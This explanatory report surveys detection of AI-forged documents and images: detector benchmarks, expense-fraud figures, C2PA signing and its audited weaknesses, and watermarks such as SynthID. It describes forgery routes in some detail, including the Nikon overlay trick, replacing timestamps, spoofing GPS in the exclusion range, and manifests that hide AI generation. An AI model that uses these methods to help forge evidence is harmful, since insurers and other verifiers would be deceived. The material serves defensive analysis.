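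Training on more kinds of forgery may help further. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a single detector for several kinds of fake image. The detector reached 95.8% accuracy on a set of GPT Image 2 pictures and averaged 78.7 on a group of document benchmarks, against 67.4 for the next best method, though those benchmarks consist largely of older kinds of edit. Combining tasks does not guarantee good results, since SICA, another detector meant to cover both document forgery and generated images, averaged 53.7% on AIGDoc.

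### Finding one altered number

AIGDoc tests whether a detector can classify a whole image, while *AIForge-Doc* also tests whether it can find the altered field. Software chose one numeric field on each of 4,061 real receipts and forms and picked a plausible new value. It cut out the field with some surrounding text, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image or Ideogram v2 Edit to change the number, and pasted only the field back into the page. An edit took under a second and cost about one cent. The median edit covered 0.9% of the page.

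On 812 forged and 812 genuine pages, TruFor scored an AUC of 75.1%. A detector trained on DocTamper, a large collection of conventional document edits, scored 56.3%, compared with 98% on DocTamper's own test pages. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, scored 50.9% when the team asked it whether a number had changed.

TruFor did better at the pixel level, separating edited pixels from untouched ones with an AUC of 91.6%. So the edits do leave traces, and the claim that their noise matches the surroundings is too strong, but TruFor's overall score poorly reflected those traces. The test may also understate TruFor's ability, because the team shrank large pages to fit within 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The largest scans shrank roughly sevenfold, which probably destroyed most of the noise evidence.

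*DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 14 detectors tested on eight older collections. Many detectors were fairly good at scoring altered pixels above genuine ones, but flagged almost none of the altered pixels at the usual threshold of 0.5. Their designers had expected edits to cover 10–30% of a picture, but the edits in these collections covered only 0.27–4.17%. In representative cases, choosing a new threshold from just ten local documents recovered 39–55% of the lost performance. The two benchmarks share an author who works at Scam.ai, which *Access Scam.AI Research Dataset* describes as a company that does research on deepfake detection. The company has an interest in showing that existing detectors fall short, although both benchmarks use public data.

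Training data is another weakness. In *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding*, Dhouib, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors learn patterns specific to the program that generated their training forgeries, such as its few fonts, and then fail on forgeries made by people. Their detector, DiffNet, passes its internal features through filters whose weights add up to zero, so uniform areas give no response and only differences between neighbouring areas remain. This improved results on human-made forgeries and unfamiliar documents by around 30% over the previous best method. Another approach is to add a protective watermark to the page in advance, though *VeriOrigin* (2026) located AIForge-Doc edits much less well after JPEG compression.

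TextShield-R1 takes a different approach and gives reasons for its verdict. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TextShield-R1*, started from a language model that can read images and trained it in stages:

1. The model practised on forged photographs of ordinary scenes, which are plentiful and easier. It had to tell genuine, altered and fully generated pictures apart and locate the altered object. Reading exercises in between kept it from forgetting how to read text.
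2. It studied a small number of forged text images with written explanations.
3. It then practised on many more images without explanations, through reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for the right verdict, for recognising whether the forger had pasted or generated the text, for locating the text, for reading it correctly and for using the required format.

Such models often read an altered word correctly but draw the box around it in the wrong place. TextShield-R1 therefore runs a separate text-recognition program, looks for a matching word nearby and uses that program's box instead. Qu and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, also built a benchmark with 45,971 fake and 45,514 genuine images in 16 languages. They report that their model clearly outperforms earlier ones.

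None of the rewards in the last stage depends on whether the stated reasons are correct. The model could find the right number and give a convincing but wrong explanation. A claims handler should use the explanation as a guide to where to look.

Some forgeries leave nothing for an image detector to examine. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents rewrite names, addresses and account numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The agents edited the PDF text directly and kept the original fonts and layout. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the edits, made 132 judgements on the edited files. Only 14 of those judgements cited real evidence of forgery, and in every case the evidence was a mismatched identifier, such as two different endings for the same account number. No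 remark about a document's appearance pointed to an actual edit.

This study also involved Scam.ai, and it had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so the 10.6% is not a general detection rate. The mismatches the reviewers missed are more informative than that figure, since they reported 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the same application. Software that compares account numbers across files could probably catch most of these mismatches until forgers start running the same check.

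### Forged receipts in real use

Most figures on forged receipts come from companies that sell protection against them. The most cited figures come from AppZen, which audits expense claims. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reports that AI has overtaken website templates as the most common way to fake a receipt. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), AI-generated receipts made up none of the fakes AppZen flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The headline overstates this finding, because the 71% is a share of the fake receipts AppZen caught, and expense fraud also includes claiming private purchases with genuine receipts.

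The sums are small. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in all, or about $100 a receipt and $850 a company. Fakes made from templates averaged $182. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says that fakes are still an "extremely small percentage" of receipts submitted, and that fraudsters choose amounts below automatic approval limits. Much of the growth in AI-generated receipts may therefore come from fraudsters switching tools.

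Other vendors' figures also suggest low rates of AI-generated receipts. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025) reports that SAP Concur flagged about 1% of the receipts that one of its auditing products checked as possibly AI-generated. Expensify found hundreds a month among millions of receipts. Both companies sell expense software, and their figures include false alarms and omit fakes their systems missed.

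Surveys suggest much higher rates than the vendors' counts do. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI*, 19% of American respondents said they had used AI to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate one and 6% to replace a lost receipt for a real purchase. In Britain, 29% admitted to using AI to generate or manipulate receipts, according to Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*. Emburse also sells expense software, and surveyed 1,000 people online in each country. Either detectors miss nearly everything or these respondents are unlike most employees. We can't tell which from the surveys or the vendors' counts, so the true rate remains unknown.

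### What a flag is worth in automated intake

Suppose a company receives 10,000 documents, 100 of them fake, as in the earlier example of laboratory reports, but its detector performs as DDA did in the pilot. With a sensitivity of 59%, the detector catches 59 of the fakes. At the same 5% false-alarm rate as before, it also flags 495 genuine documents, so roughly one in nine of the 554 flags is correct.

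Each flag is substantial evidence, multiplying the odds that a document is fake by 59/5, or about 12, but those odds started at 1 to 99. If only one document in 10,000 is fake, which is closer to Expensify's count, about one flag in 850 is right. For half the flags to be right when 1% of documents are fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% while the test still caught the same share of fakes, which a stricter threshold alone could not achieve.

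Rejecting every flagged document would turn away even more genuine documents per fake than in the laboratory example. Software that paid every unflagged claim would pay 41 fakes, about one in every 230 documents it let through. One document in 100 was fake before the check, so a pass reduces the risk, though by less than a user might assume. The example is also generous to DDA, which performed at about chance on pages from GPT Image 2.

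A flag is therefore a reason to check evidence other than the image. For a receipt, the card record can show whether a payment of that amount went to that merchant at that time. PYMNTS calls this check the only defence left because, it says, a generated receipt contains nothing to detect. The document-trained detector's 83.9% on GPT Image 2 pages contradicts that claim, but checking the card record is still sound advice. *Expenses fraud* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, also recommends looking at the context of a claim and having merchants send digital receipts directly.

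Invoices need a different check. In their review of image generators, Wu and colleagues describe fraud in which criminals break into a supplier's email and change the payment instructions. The order and the supplier are real, so matching the invoice to the order will not reveal the fraud. The company can confirm the bank details by calling the supplier on a number it already had.

Sending every flagged document to a person may stop less fraud than it seems. In a survey by Medius, which sells payments software, 87% of finance executives said they had let through a small claim they believed was fraudulent (*87% of Finance Professionals Have Ignored Fraudulent Expenses, Reimbursements, or Claims*, 2026). Software can match card records for every receipt, flagged or not, at little cost. This check would miss a family dinner that an employee put on the company card as a client meeting, but it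 would correctly clear an employee who used AI to replace a lost receipt for a real purchase. A perfect image detector would flag that second claim.

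## Signed capture records: the Nikon forgery and the 2026 audit of C2PA

A card record can confirm a receipt, but an insurer rarely has anything to check a photograph of a dented car door against. C2PA tries to supply such a record by having the camera sign the picture and a description of how it was made at the moment of capture. More than 300 organisations and individuals take part in the coalition, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

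### From the shutter to the validator

Suppose a loss adjuster photographs the door with a C2PA-enabled camera and later crops the picture. C2PA (2026) sets out the procedure in version 2.3 of its specification, and C2PA (2025) explains it in a paper that answers common criticisms. The main steps are these:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. They can include the camera's model, the location and a thumbnail. Two are compulsory: a list of the actions behind the file, here only its creation, and a hash of the file.
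2. To compute that hash, the camera skips the bytes that will hold the manifest, because a hash cannot cover itself. C2PA calls the skipped positions the exclusion range.
3. The camera hashes each assertion and lists the results in a document called the claim. It signs the claim with its private key and embeds everything in the JPEG. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest.
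4. If the camera is online, it can also send a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority and store the signed reply. This step is optional. Software can add a timestamp later, provided the camera's certificate has not expired.
5. When the adjuster crops the picture in a compatible editor, the editor writes a second manifest. This names the original as the "parent" of the new file, records whether the original passed validation and lists the crop as an action. The editor hashes the new file and signs the new claim.
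6. The insurer's validator starts from the newest manifest. It checks the signature and its certificate, any timestamp, the assertions and the recorded history, and it recomputes the hash of the file.

In symbols, if H is the hash function and A₁ to Aₙ are the assertions, the signature and the timestamp are

σ = Sign_camera(H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ))

τ = Sign_authority(H(σ), t)

where t is the time. If someone paints over the dent, the file no longer matches the hash in its assertion. If they correct that assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if they correct the claim, σ fails.

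After the crop, the insurer can test only the newest hash against the pixels, because the hash in the first manifest is of the uncropped file, which the insurer doesn't have. For the earlier part of the history, the insurer has to trust that the editor checked the original properly.

The validator establishes whose key it is by checking whether the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Authorities join the list through C2PA's conformance programme, which also covers cameras, editing software and validators. The makers of these products sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that each product meets the requirements. A camera's certificate records a security level, based on how well the device protects its key and the pictures it signs.

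If every check passes, the insurer has good evidence that a device with a listed certificate signed these statements and that the bytes covered by the hash have not changed since. The insurer still doesn't know whether the dent came from the accident, and C2PA explicitly does not judge whether provenance information is true.

### How a Nikon camera signed a flying pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. Nikon (2025) announced that photographers could prove that a picture came from a Nikon camera and, if they used compatible editing software, that nobody had made misleading edits. No manifest can prove the claim about edits, because software can record that someone cropped a picture but not whether the crop misleads. Nikon's manual makes a weaker claim, that the record is difficult to tamper with.

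Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way round it. The camera's multiple exposure mode can overlay a new shot on a raw picture already on the memory card, but it did not check where the earlier picture came from. Horshack used a picture from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate, and the first camera signed the combination as its own photograph, although it had captured none of the visible content. The result passed the online validator of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA.

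In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture, in which a pug in a pilot's uniform flies an airliner. The file's integrity was sound, since nobody had changed it after signing, and the signature correctly identified the camera. But the picture came from an image generator, and its content was false. Horshack had found an ordinary camera feature that let an outside picture reach the signing step, so he didn't need to break any cryptography or steal a key.

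Nikon had stated at launch that pictures edited inside the camera would carry no provenance information. An overlay is arguably such an edit, so Nikon's engineers may have had the right rule but failed to apply it to overlays. PetaPixel suggested that the multiple-exposure mode could refuse unsigned pictures, or the camera could leave all multiple exposures unsigned.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). This stopped cameras from obtaining new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud service. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025)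 quotes the email, which also told users that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures, including genuine ones, as proof of provenance.

Even so, the pug image continued to pass validation. C2PA's software could check whether a certificate had been withdrawn, but the available validation tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures correctly failed. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could and that the remaining problem was in the validators.

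In their security audit of C2PA, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) submitted an AI image signed with Horshack's camera to two validators from C2PA's list of conforming products. Adobe Inspect reported the signature as valid, and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the certificate's revocation, so Verifieddit may have reached the right verdict for some other reason.

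The audit's dates for this test are inconsistent. Its summary dates the revocation to November 2025 and the test to "over six months later", but the summary is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November. The revocation more likely happened in September, because PetaPixel reported on 22 September that Horshack's pictures were already failing the forced check. An April test would then have come seven months after the revocation. The researchers revised their full paper on 2 June, so a later test is also possible, but it would not explain the failures in September.

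### What the auditors tested

Eleven researchers carried out the audit, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One works at the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since it appeared in 2021. Golaszewski and colleagues say their full analysis covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. Their summary extends the main criticisms to versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the specification.

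In a February talk under the same title, Golaszewski and Krawetz (2026) described how the team examined the rules in the specification, ran sample files through several public validators, tested Google's Pixel 10 phone and built a formal model of the protocol. For the model, they used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that starts from what one party has seen, such as a correctly signed claim received by a validator, and works out the different sequences of messages that could have led there. The attacker in such a model can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. If the camera and the validator hold the same value in every possible sequence, they are certain to agree on it.

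The team identified two security goals that C2PA sets for itself:

- Claim integrity: a validator can detect tampering with the manifest's statements.
- Weak file integrity: a validator can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion range.

They added three that they consider essential for any system of this kind:

- Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
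- Validator consistency: validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict on a claim.
- Strong file integrity: a validator can detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata that C2PA doesn't manage.

### Revoked certificates and replaceable timestamps

C2PA left revocation checks optional to protect privacy. It permits only one method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator queries the certification authority about a particular certificate, so the authority learns that somebody is examining a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that revocation lists, which C2PA forbids, would be more private as well as safer. A validator would download the whole list and look up the certificate itself, so the authority would not learn which one it was checking.

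C2PA recommends that the signing device fetch its own certificate's status and store it in the manifest. The validator then doesn't have to query for the status, but the stored status may be out of date by the time someone reads it. A Z6 III that did this in early September would have recorded, correctly at the time, that its certificate was good. Software can be set up to add a newer status later.

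The auditors conclude that the lack of compulsory checks defeats all five goals, because someone with a compromised key can change anything in a file and sign it again. In February, Golaszewski and Krawetz had written that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making tampering with assertions detectable. That claim applies to attackers without a key, who can't alter the assertions unnoticed. An attacker with a revoked key can do so if the validator doesn't check for revocation. Even a compulsory check would miss forgeries with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation.

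In the two formulas above, the timestamp τ depends on the signature σ, but not the other way round. Anyone who has the file can therefore replace the timestamp with a new one for the same signature, and the signature will still verify. In the formal model, the camera and the validator always agreed on the assertions but not always on the timestamp. The team also altered the timestamp on a real image, and validators displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

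An honest timestamping authority certifies only the current time, so this attack should make old photographs look newer but not make new ones look older. That may be enough for insurance fraud. Someone whose car was damaged in March could buy a policy in May, obtain a new timestamp for the March photograph in June and present the damage as recent. The camera's assertions might still give the March date, but the insurer would have to compare it with the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues propose storing evidence of the time among the signed assertions, where nobody could replace it without invalidating the signature.

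### A moved photograph and an expired file

C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at its highest assurance level when the team tested it. The team took a photograph with a Pixel 10 Pro and changed the location stored in the file. The hash still matched because the phone had put the GPS data in the exclusion range, the part of the file the hash doesn't cover. Proofmode Verify, another conforming validator, displayed the false location and detected nothing wrong.

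This doesn't technically violate weak file integrity, because C2PA never claimed to protect bytes in the exclusion range. The location is there so that photographers can delete it before publishing a picture without invalidating the signature. But anyone who can delete the location this way can also replace it.

The specification's example of a camera photograph puts the location in a signed assertion. C2PA also lets an editor remove an assertion and declare the removal in a new claim, which would protect the photographer's privacy without letting a stranger falsify the location. The auditors suggest a related method that uses additional signatures. Until phones adopt a method like these, software that extracts a location from a signed photograph and passes it to a language model shouldn't assume that the signature covers the location.

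Signed files can also stop validating over time. The auditors examined an image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. It validated in January 2025 but failed a year later in two prominent validators, although the file had not changed. The auditors attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. If a file has no trusted timestamp, a validator cannot determine whether it was signed before or after the certificate expired.

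C2PA acknowledges the problem and recommends adding a timestamp before the certificate expires. Yet in the specification, C2PA states that its example photograph "would remain valid indefinitely" without mentioning a timestamp in that photograph's manifest. This matters for records that an organisation must keep. Golaszewski and colleagues cite US rules that require election records to be kept for 22 months and some financial records for 25 months. A knowledge base that holds such files should record each file's validation result on the day it arrives. Otherwise, if validation fails two years later, the cause could be tampering or an expired certificate.

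### Why validators disagree

Besides the Nikon picture, the auditors found other images that one validator accepted and another rejected. Tools could also give conflicting answers about whether an image was AI-generated.

The specification makes such conflicts likely. A validator needs to support only one version of it, and may ignore any element it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. Two programs can therefore follow the rules and read the same file differently. In version 2.2, manifests also did not record which version of the specification the signer had used, so a validator had to work this out from the contents.

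The conformance programme may not remove these differences because, according to the auditors, certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. The auditors say that nobody examines the source code or how the product behaves, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA describes the programme as open to third-party testing, and it does have detailed security requirements for products that create manifests. Both accounts can be right, because the programme can allow outside tests without requiring them. The programme was very new when the auditors studied it.

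Comparing several online validators is a poor way to check medical or legal files. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reviewed the audit during a placement at the security company NCC Group and reports that public upload services receive the entire file, the user's IP address and the time of the check. Even validation on the user's own device sent background requests to a server once a minute. Checking a picture could therefore expose a patient or a journalist's source.

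### Replies and repairs

C2PA had answered several of these criticisms in its 2025 paper, seven months before the audit appeared. It pointed out that the type of certificate it uses has secured websites and PDFs for decades. The auditors accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested but object to how the specification combines the parts.

C2PA also distinguishes the specification from the products that implement it. A device with limited resources may implement only some features, and a faulty product is a matter for the conformance programme. The dispute is largely about optional features, which C2PA believes let very different devices share one format and the auditors believe lead to contradictory results. Someone who receives a file can't easily tell which options the signer and the validator used, so they have good reason to side with the auditors.

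Version 2.3 of the specification, released in January 2026, adopted some of the auditors' suggestions. A manifest can now include the specification version its maker followed, and an editor can record which trust list it used to check earlier manifests. This information helps explain disagreements but doesn't prevent them, and the version field is optional. Version 2.3 also allowed exclusion ranges in another type of hash, which moves the specification further from protecting the whole file. The auditors say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Google's first Pixel 10 software left important camera metadata out of its signed claims, but Google later adopted some of the suggestions for the phone.

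Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, applies trusted timestamps and verifies a picture's history. It supports two camera models and began its rollout in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Routine timestamping should prevent failures like the one in Arizona, though it doesn't stop someone from replacing the timestamp afterwards.

The auditors advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures until revocation checks are compulsory, timestamps are securely bound and independent experts audit certified products. An insurer can address some of these problems now by running a validator on its own machines, switching on the revocation check, timestamping files on arrival and marking any unsigned metadata as unsigned. If a model then assesses the claim, it should receive the signer's identity and the result of each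 check, because the word "valid" alone would not show whether revocation had been checked. With those precautions, a valid manifest is useful evidence for a routine claim, because a forger would need a working key, a flaw like Nikon's or a staged scene.

### Securing the path from the sensor

Horshack's picture entered the camera through its memory card. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) examines an earlier point, the connection between the image sensor and the processor. In nearly all current devices, pixels cross this connection unencrypted and without proof of their origin. Someone with access to the hardware can feed in a fabricated video, and the device will sign it as if its sensor had captured the scene, because the signing software has no way to check where the pixels it receives came from.

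In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other. The sensor encrypts each frame and attaches a code that the processor uses to detect any change. A counter that increases with every frame prevents anyone from replaying an old frame. The processor then decrypts, converts and signs the picture inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip isolated from the main operating system. The signing key never leaves that area, which is meant to prevent attackers from extracting it. The security company ElcomSoft had extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras with earlier authentication systems.

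The car industry has a similar standard for the connection between camera and processor, because driver-assistance computers need trustworthy camera data. That standard protects the data only as far as the processor, whereas Jang's design produces a C2PA file that an outsider can check.

Such hardware would have stopped the pug forgery if its isolated area signed only frames that had just arrived from the sensor, because an overlay from the memory card would get no signature. The gap would return if the manufacturer let the isolated area accept stored pictures to support multiple exposures. Jang offers an architecture and a roadmap informed by prototypes, so the design's resistance to attack in a commercial camera has yet to be shown.

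*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) is another attempt to deal with the loss of manifests. Manufacturers measure how each sensor's pixels differ and store the corrections in a calibration map. Ryan's camera uses a hash of this map as a secret. For each photograph, it sends a server a hash of the pixels and an encrypted copy of the secret. The manufacturer confirms that the secret belongs to a real camera, but doesn't receive the pixel hash. The server then adds the pixel hash to a shared ledger, which press-freedom and fact-checking organisations would run. Anyone could later hash a picture and look it up, even if a website had stripped its metadata.

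Ryan maintains that this works after every kind of social media processing, but that is hard to reconcile with the design, because the ledger stores an ordinary hash of the pixels. Recompression changes the pixels, so a recompressed copy would not match unless someone registered it too. The prototype is a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, with a camera attached, and Ryan's speeds for a full network are projections. Ryan acknowledges that staged photographs would pass. Under either design, a genuine camera pointed at a screen would also produce a validly signed photograph of the pug.

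### When a file has no manifest

A manifest is lost when a platform strips an image's metadata or someone takes a screenshot. Someone can also delete it on purpose, for instance to hide a statement that AI generated the image. According to C2PA's security guidance, the system offers no protection against complete removal. A signer can store a copy of the manifest elsewhere, and a watermark or fingerprint of the image may then lead back to that copy.

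The fewer genuine files have a manifest, the less a missing one suggests forgery. If 2% of the genuine photographs that reach an insurer are signed, and none of the fakes are, a missing manifest multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. An AI system that treated every unsigned picture as suspect would cast doubt on 98% of the genuine ones.

The insurer could instead ask customers to take their pictures in an app that signs them. If 99% of genuine photographs then arrived with a valid manifest, a missing manifest would multiply the odds that a picture was fake by 1/0.01, or 100, compared with about 12 for a flag from the DDA detector in the earlier example. With one fake in every 100 claims, about half of the unsigned pictures would be fake. That would justify asking for a new photograph or sending an adjuster, but not refusing the claim, because the other half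 would come from honest customers whose app had failed. Forgers would also adapt, most simply by using the app to photograph a picture of someone else's car.

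## When a signed record and an invisible watermark disagree

A screenshot of an image loses the signed manifest but may keep a watermark such as Google's SynthID. OpenAI now adds both a manifest and SynthID to the images it generates. An intake system can therefore have two pieces of evidence about an image's origin, and they can contradict each other.

### How SynthID marks and reads a picture

SynthID's encoder and decoder are both neural networks, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image*. The encoder runs after the generator and requires no information about it, so many different models can share one watermark. The decoder does not need the original picture.

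Training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random change such as a crop or JPEG compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The visible difference d between the original and the marked copy must stay below a limit ε. Training uses damaged copies, so the decoder learns to find marks that survive damage. Raising ε would make the mark more resistant to damage but easier to see.

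The decoder produces a score, which software compares with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. If k of those score at least as high as the new picture, then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If the software flags a file only when p is at most 0.001, then no more than nine of 9,999 comparison pictures can score as high as a flagged file. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1%, provided the new pictures resemble the comparison set. A company that checks scanned receipts would therefore want receipts in that set. A second test against marked pictures lets the software abstain when the score is unclear.

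The watermark can also carry a message, for instance to identify the generator. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

### What the watermark misses

Many generators add no watermark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually turn its watermark off. One research team did this with Stable Diffusion XL for the experiment described below.

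Watermarks also get damaged, as may have happened to some copies of the fake Maduro picture. People may also remove them deliberately. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a 2026 attack that strips watermarks from AI-generated images, and EBU Spotlight mentions public tools that claim to remove SynthID.

Gowal and colleagues list nearly uniform images, along with black-and-white ones, among their difficult cases, and say a system may choose to leave those unmarked. A generated receipt, with black print on white paper, partly fits both descriptions.

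An attacker who can forge the watermark can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. SynthID ties its watermark to the image's content, so a watermark copied from one image should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest requiring a match with a stored fingerprint of the generated image. Neither measure helps if someone asks an AI tool to brighten a genuine photograph, because the tool may add a real watermark. OpenAI warns that a detected signal does not show whether its tools made the content or only edited it.

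In automated intake, honest use of AI editing tools can make most watermark flags wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents are fake, that 40 of the fakes carry a readable watermark, and that the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. A watermark check flags those 40 and about 10 genuine documents, so about 80% of the flagged documents are fake. If 1% of the honest senders had tidied up their photographs with an AI tool that leaves a readable watermark, the check would flag another 99 genuine documents, and only about 27% of the flagged documents would be fake.

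### A valid manifest on an AI-generated picture

Nemecek, He and colleagues showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026) how an AI-generated picture can pass a manifest check without being identified as AI-generated. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark. They then signed the same watermarked pictures with two different manifests. The accurate manifest stated that a generative model had created the picture. The misleading one listed an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the field that describes the source.

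Both manifests were cryptographically valid. The public Content Credentials Verify website described the picture as AI-generated when it carried the first manifest and as human-edited when it carried the second. The site did not check for a watermark in either case.

Nemecek and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the omission of one field, which C2PA allows. That understates their changes, because the misleading manifest also replaced the generator's name with that of a generic photo editor. They signed it with their own research certificate, and the website warned that it did not recognise the issuer. They expect that someone could avoid the warning by opening a watermarked picture in a product such as Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it with a trusted signature, but they did not test this.

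Their proposed check reads both signals:

1. Validate the manifest. If it is valid, look for a declaration of AI generation.
2. Decode the watermark, and count it as present if more than 75% of the 256 bits match the expected message.
3. If only one signal is present, or neither, record which.
4. If both are present, compare them. A manifest that declares AI generation agrees with the watermark. One that doesn't is what the team calls an "authenticated fake".

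The team ran this on 3,500 files and classified every one correctly. The files were the 500 pictures with neither signal, with only the watermark, with each manifest, and with the misleading manifest after each of three kinds of damage. The unmarked pictures matched 50.2% of the bits on average, about what guessing would give. The marked ones matched 99.9%, and none fell below 90%, even after cropping or a simulated screenshot.

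The perfect score shows that the watermark survived these changes and that the rules work when both readings are right, but it does not estimate accuracy on real uploads. The team chose the watermark and knew its message. They also made every picture with AI, so the test contained no genuine signed photographs that the check could wrongly flag. No one tried to remove the watermark. If someone succeeded in removing it, only the misleading manifest would remain, and the check would label the picture "authenticated content".

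The rules would give the same label to a picture whose manifest declares AI generation but whose watermark is gone. This flaw is easy to fix by reading the declaration whether or not there is a watermark.

### What each combination supports

An intake system should also keep a failed manifest separate from a missing one, which Nemecek and colleagues treat alike. That gives eight combinations:

| Manifest | Watermark found | No watermark found |
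|---|---|---|
| Valid, declares AI generation | Strong evidence of AI generation | Still good evidence of AI generation; the mark may be damaged, or the generator may not add one |
| Valid, declares no AI | Conflict: an AI tool probably processed the picture | The signed history stands alone, and is worth as much as its signer |
| Invalid | An AI tool probably processed the picture; do not rely on the manifest | Origin unknown; find out why validation failed |
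| Missing | An AI tool probably processed the picture, to an unknown extent | Almost no evidence either way |

Most genuine uploads will fall into the last cell, along with every fake from a generator that adds neither signal.

In the conflict case, the watermark must already have been in the image when someone last signed the file, because adding it later would have changed the pixels and broken the manifest's hash. If an editing program signed the file, the sender may have started from a generated picture or used an AI tool on a real one. If a camera signed it and the manifest lists no edits, the likelier explanations are a false alarm, a photograph of a screen or a flaw like Nikon's. The conflict alone would be a poor reason to refuse a claim, but an insurer could ask for the original file in the first case and a new photograph in the second.

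### Watermarks that locate later changes

SynthID marks what a generator produces. A laboratory or bank could instead watermark its own genuine documents, so that damage to the watermark reveals a later edit.

*VeriOrigin* (November 2026) does this with two hidden signals, a 100-bit message that identifies the source and a pattern that reveals edits. Software splits the pixels into two halves that alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. One network uses the first half to calculate small changes to the second, and another uses the changed second half to calculate changes to the first. With some extra data stored in the image, the software can reverse these steps and restore the original exactly, as long as the file is untouched. This is useful for medical images, because a hospital may not want permanent changes to the pixels.

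The document test used 100 pages from AIForge-Doc, the collection of receipts and forms with altered numbers. The researchers watermarked each genuine page, pasted in the forged field and ran the detector to outline it. The median forged field covered 0.8% of the page. VeriOrigin's F1 was 0.955, compared with 0.812 for EditGuard, an earlier protective watermark.

JPEG compression undid most of this:

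| Condition | F1 for locating the edit | Message bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.955 | 100.0% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 0.319 | 98.5% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.210 | 95.6% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.139 | 90.3% |

The message survived much better, though at 90.3% accuracy about ten bits in every hundred were still wrong. An issuer would need to add error correction to recover a document number reliably.

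An ordinary digital signature detects any change to an uncompressed file with near certainty, although it can't show where the change is. The signature fails after compression, but VeriOrigin can barely locate the edit then either. VeriOrigin's advantage over a signature is greatest when a file loses its metadata without recompression, for instance when a screenshot is saved as a full-size PNG.

The test also favored the method because the forged field went into a page whose watermark was otherwise intact. A forger who has an AI model redraw the whole page might destroy the watermark everywhere. The researchers shrank every page to 512 by 512 pixels, which is too coarse for the small print on most forms.

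### What the public checkers cover

OpenAI's website checks images, audio and PDFs for signals from its own tools. Images from ChatGPT and most of OpenAI's current models for developers carry both a manifest and SynthID. Exported PDFs carry only a manifest, so printing and rescanning one removes the only signal. In the EU, ChatGPT also watermarks its text by adjusting the random choice of words, but only approved researchers and similar institutions can use the detector. At a 1% false-alarm rate and the standard watermark strength, detection ranged from 42.2% of samples in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish.

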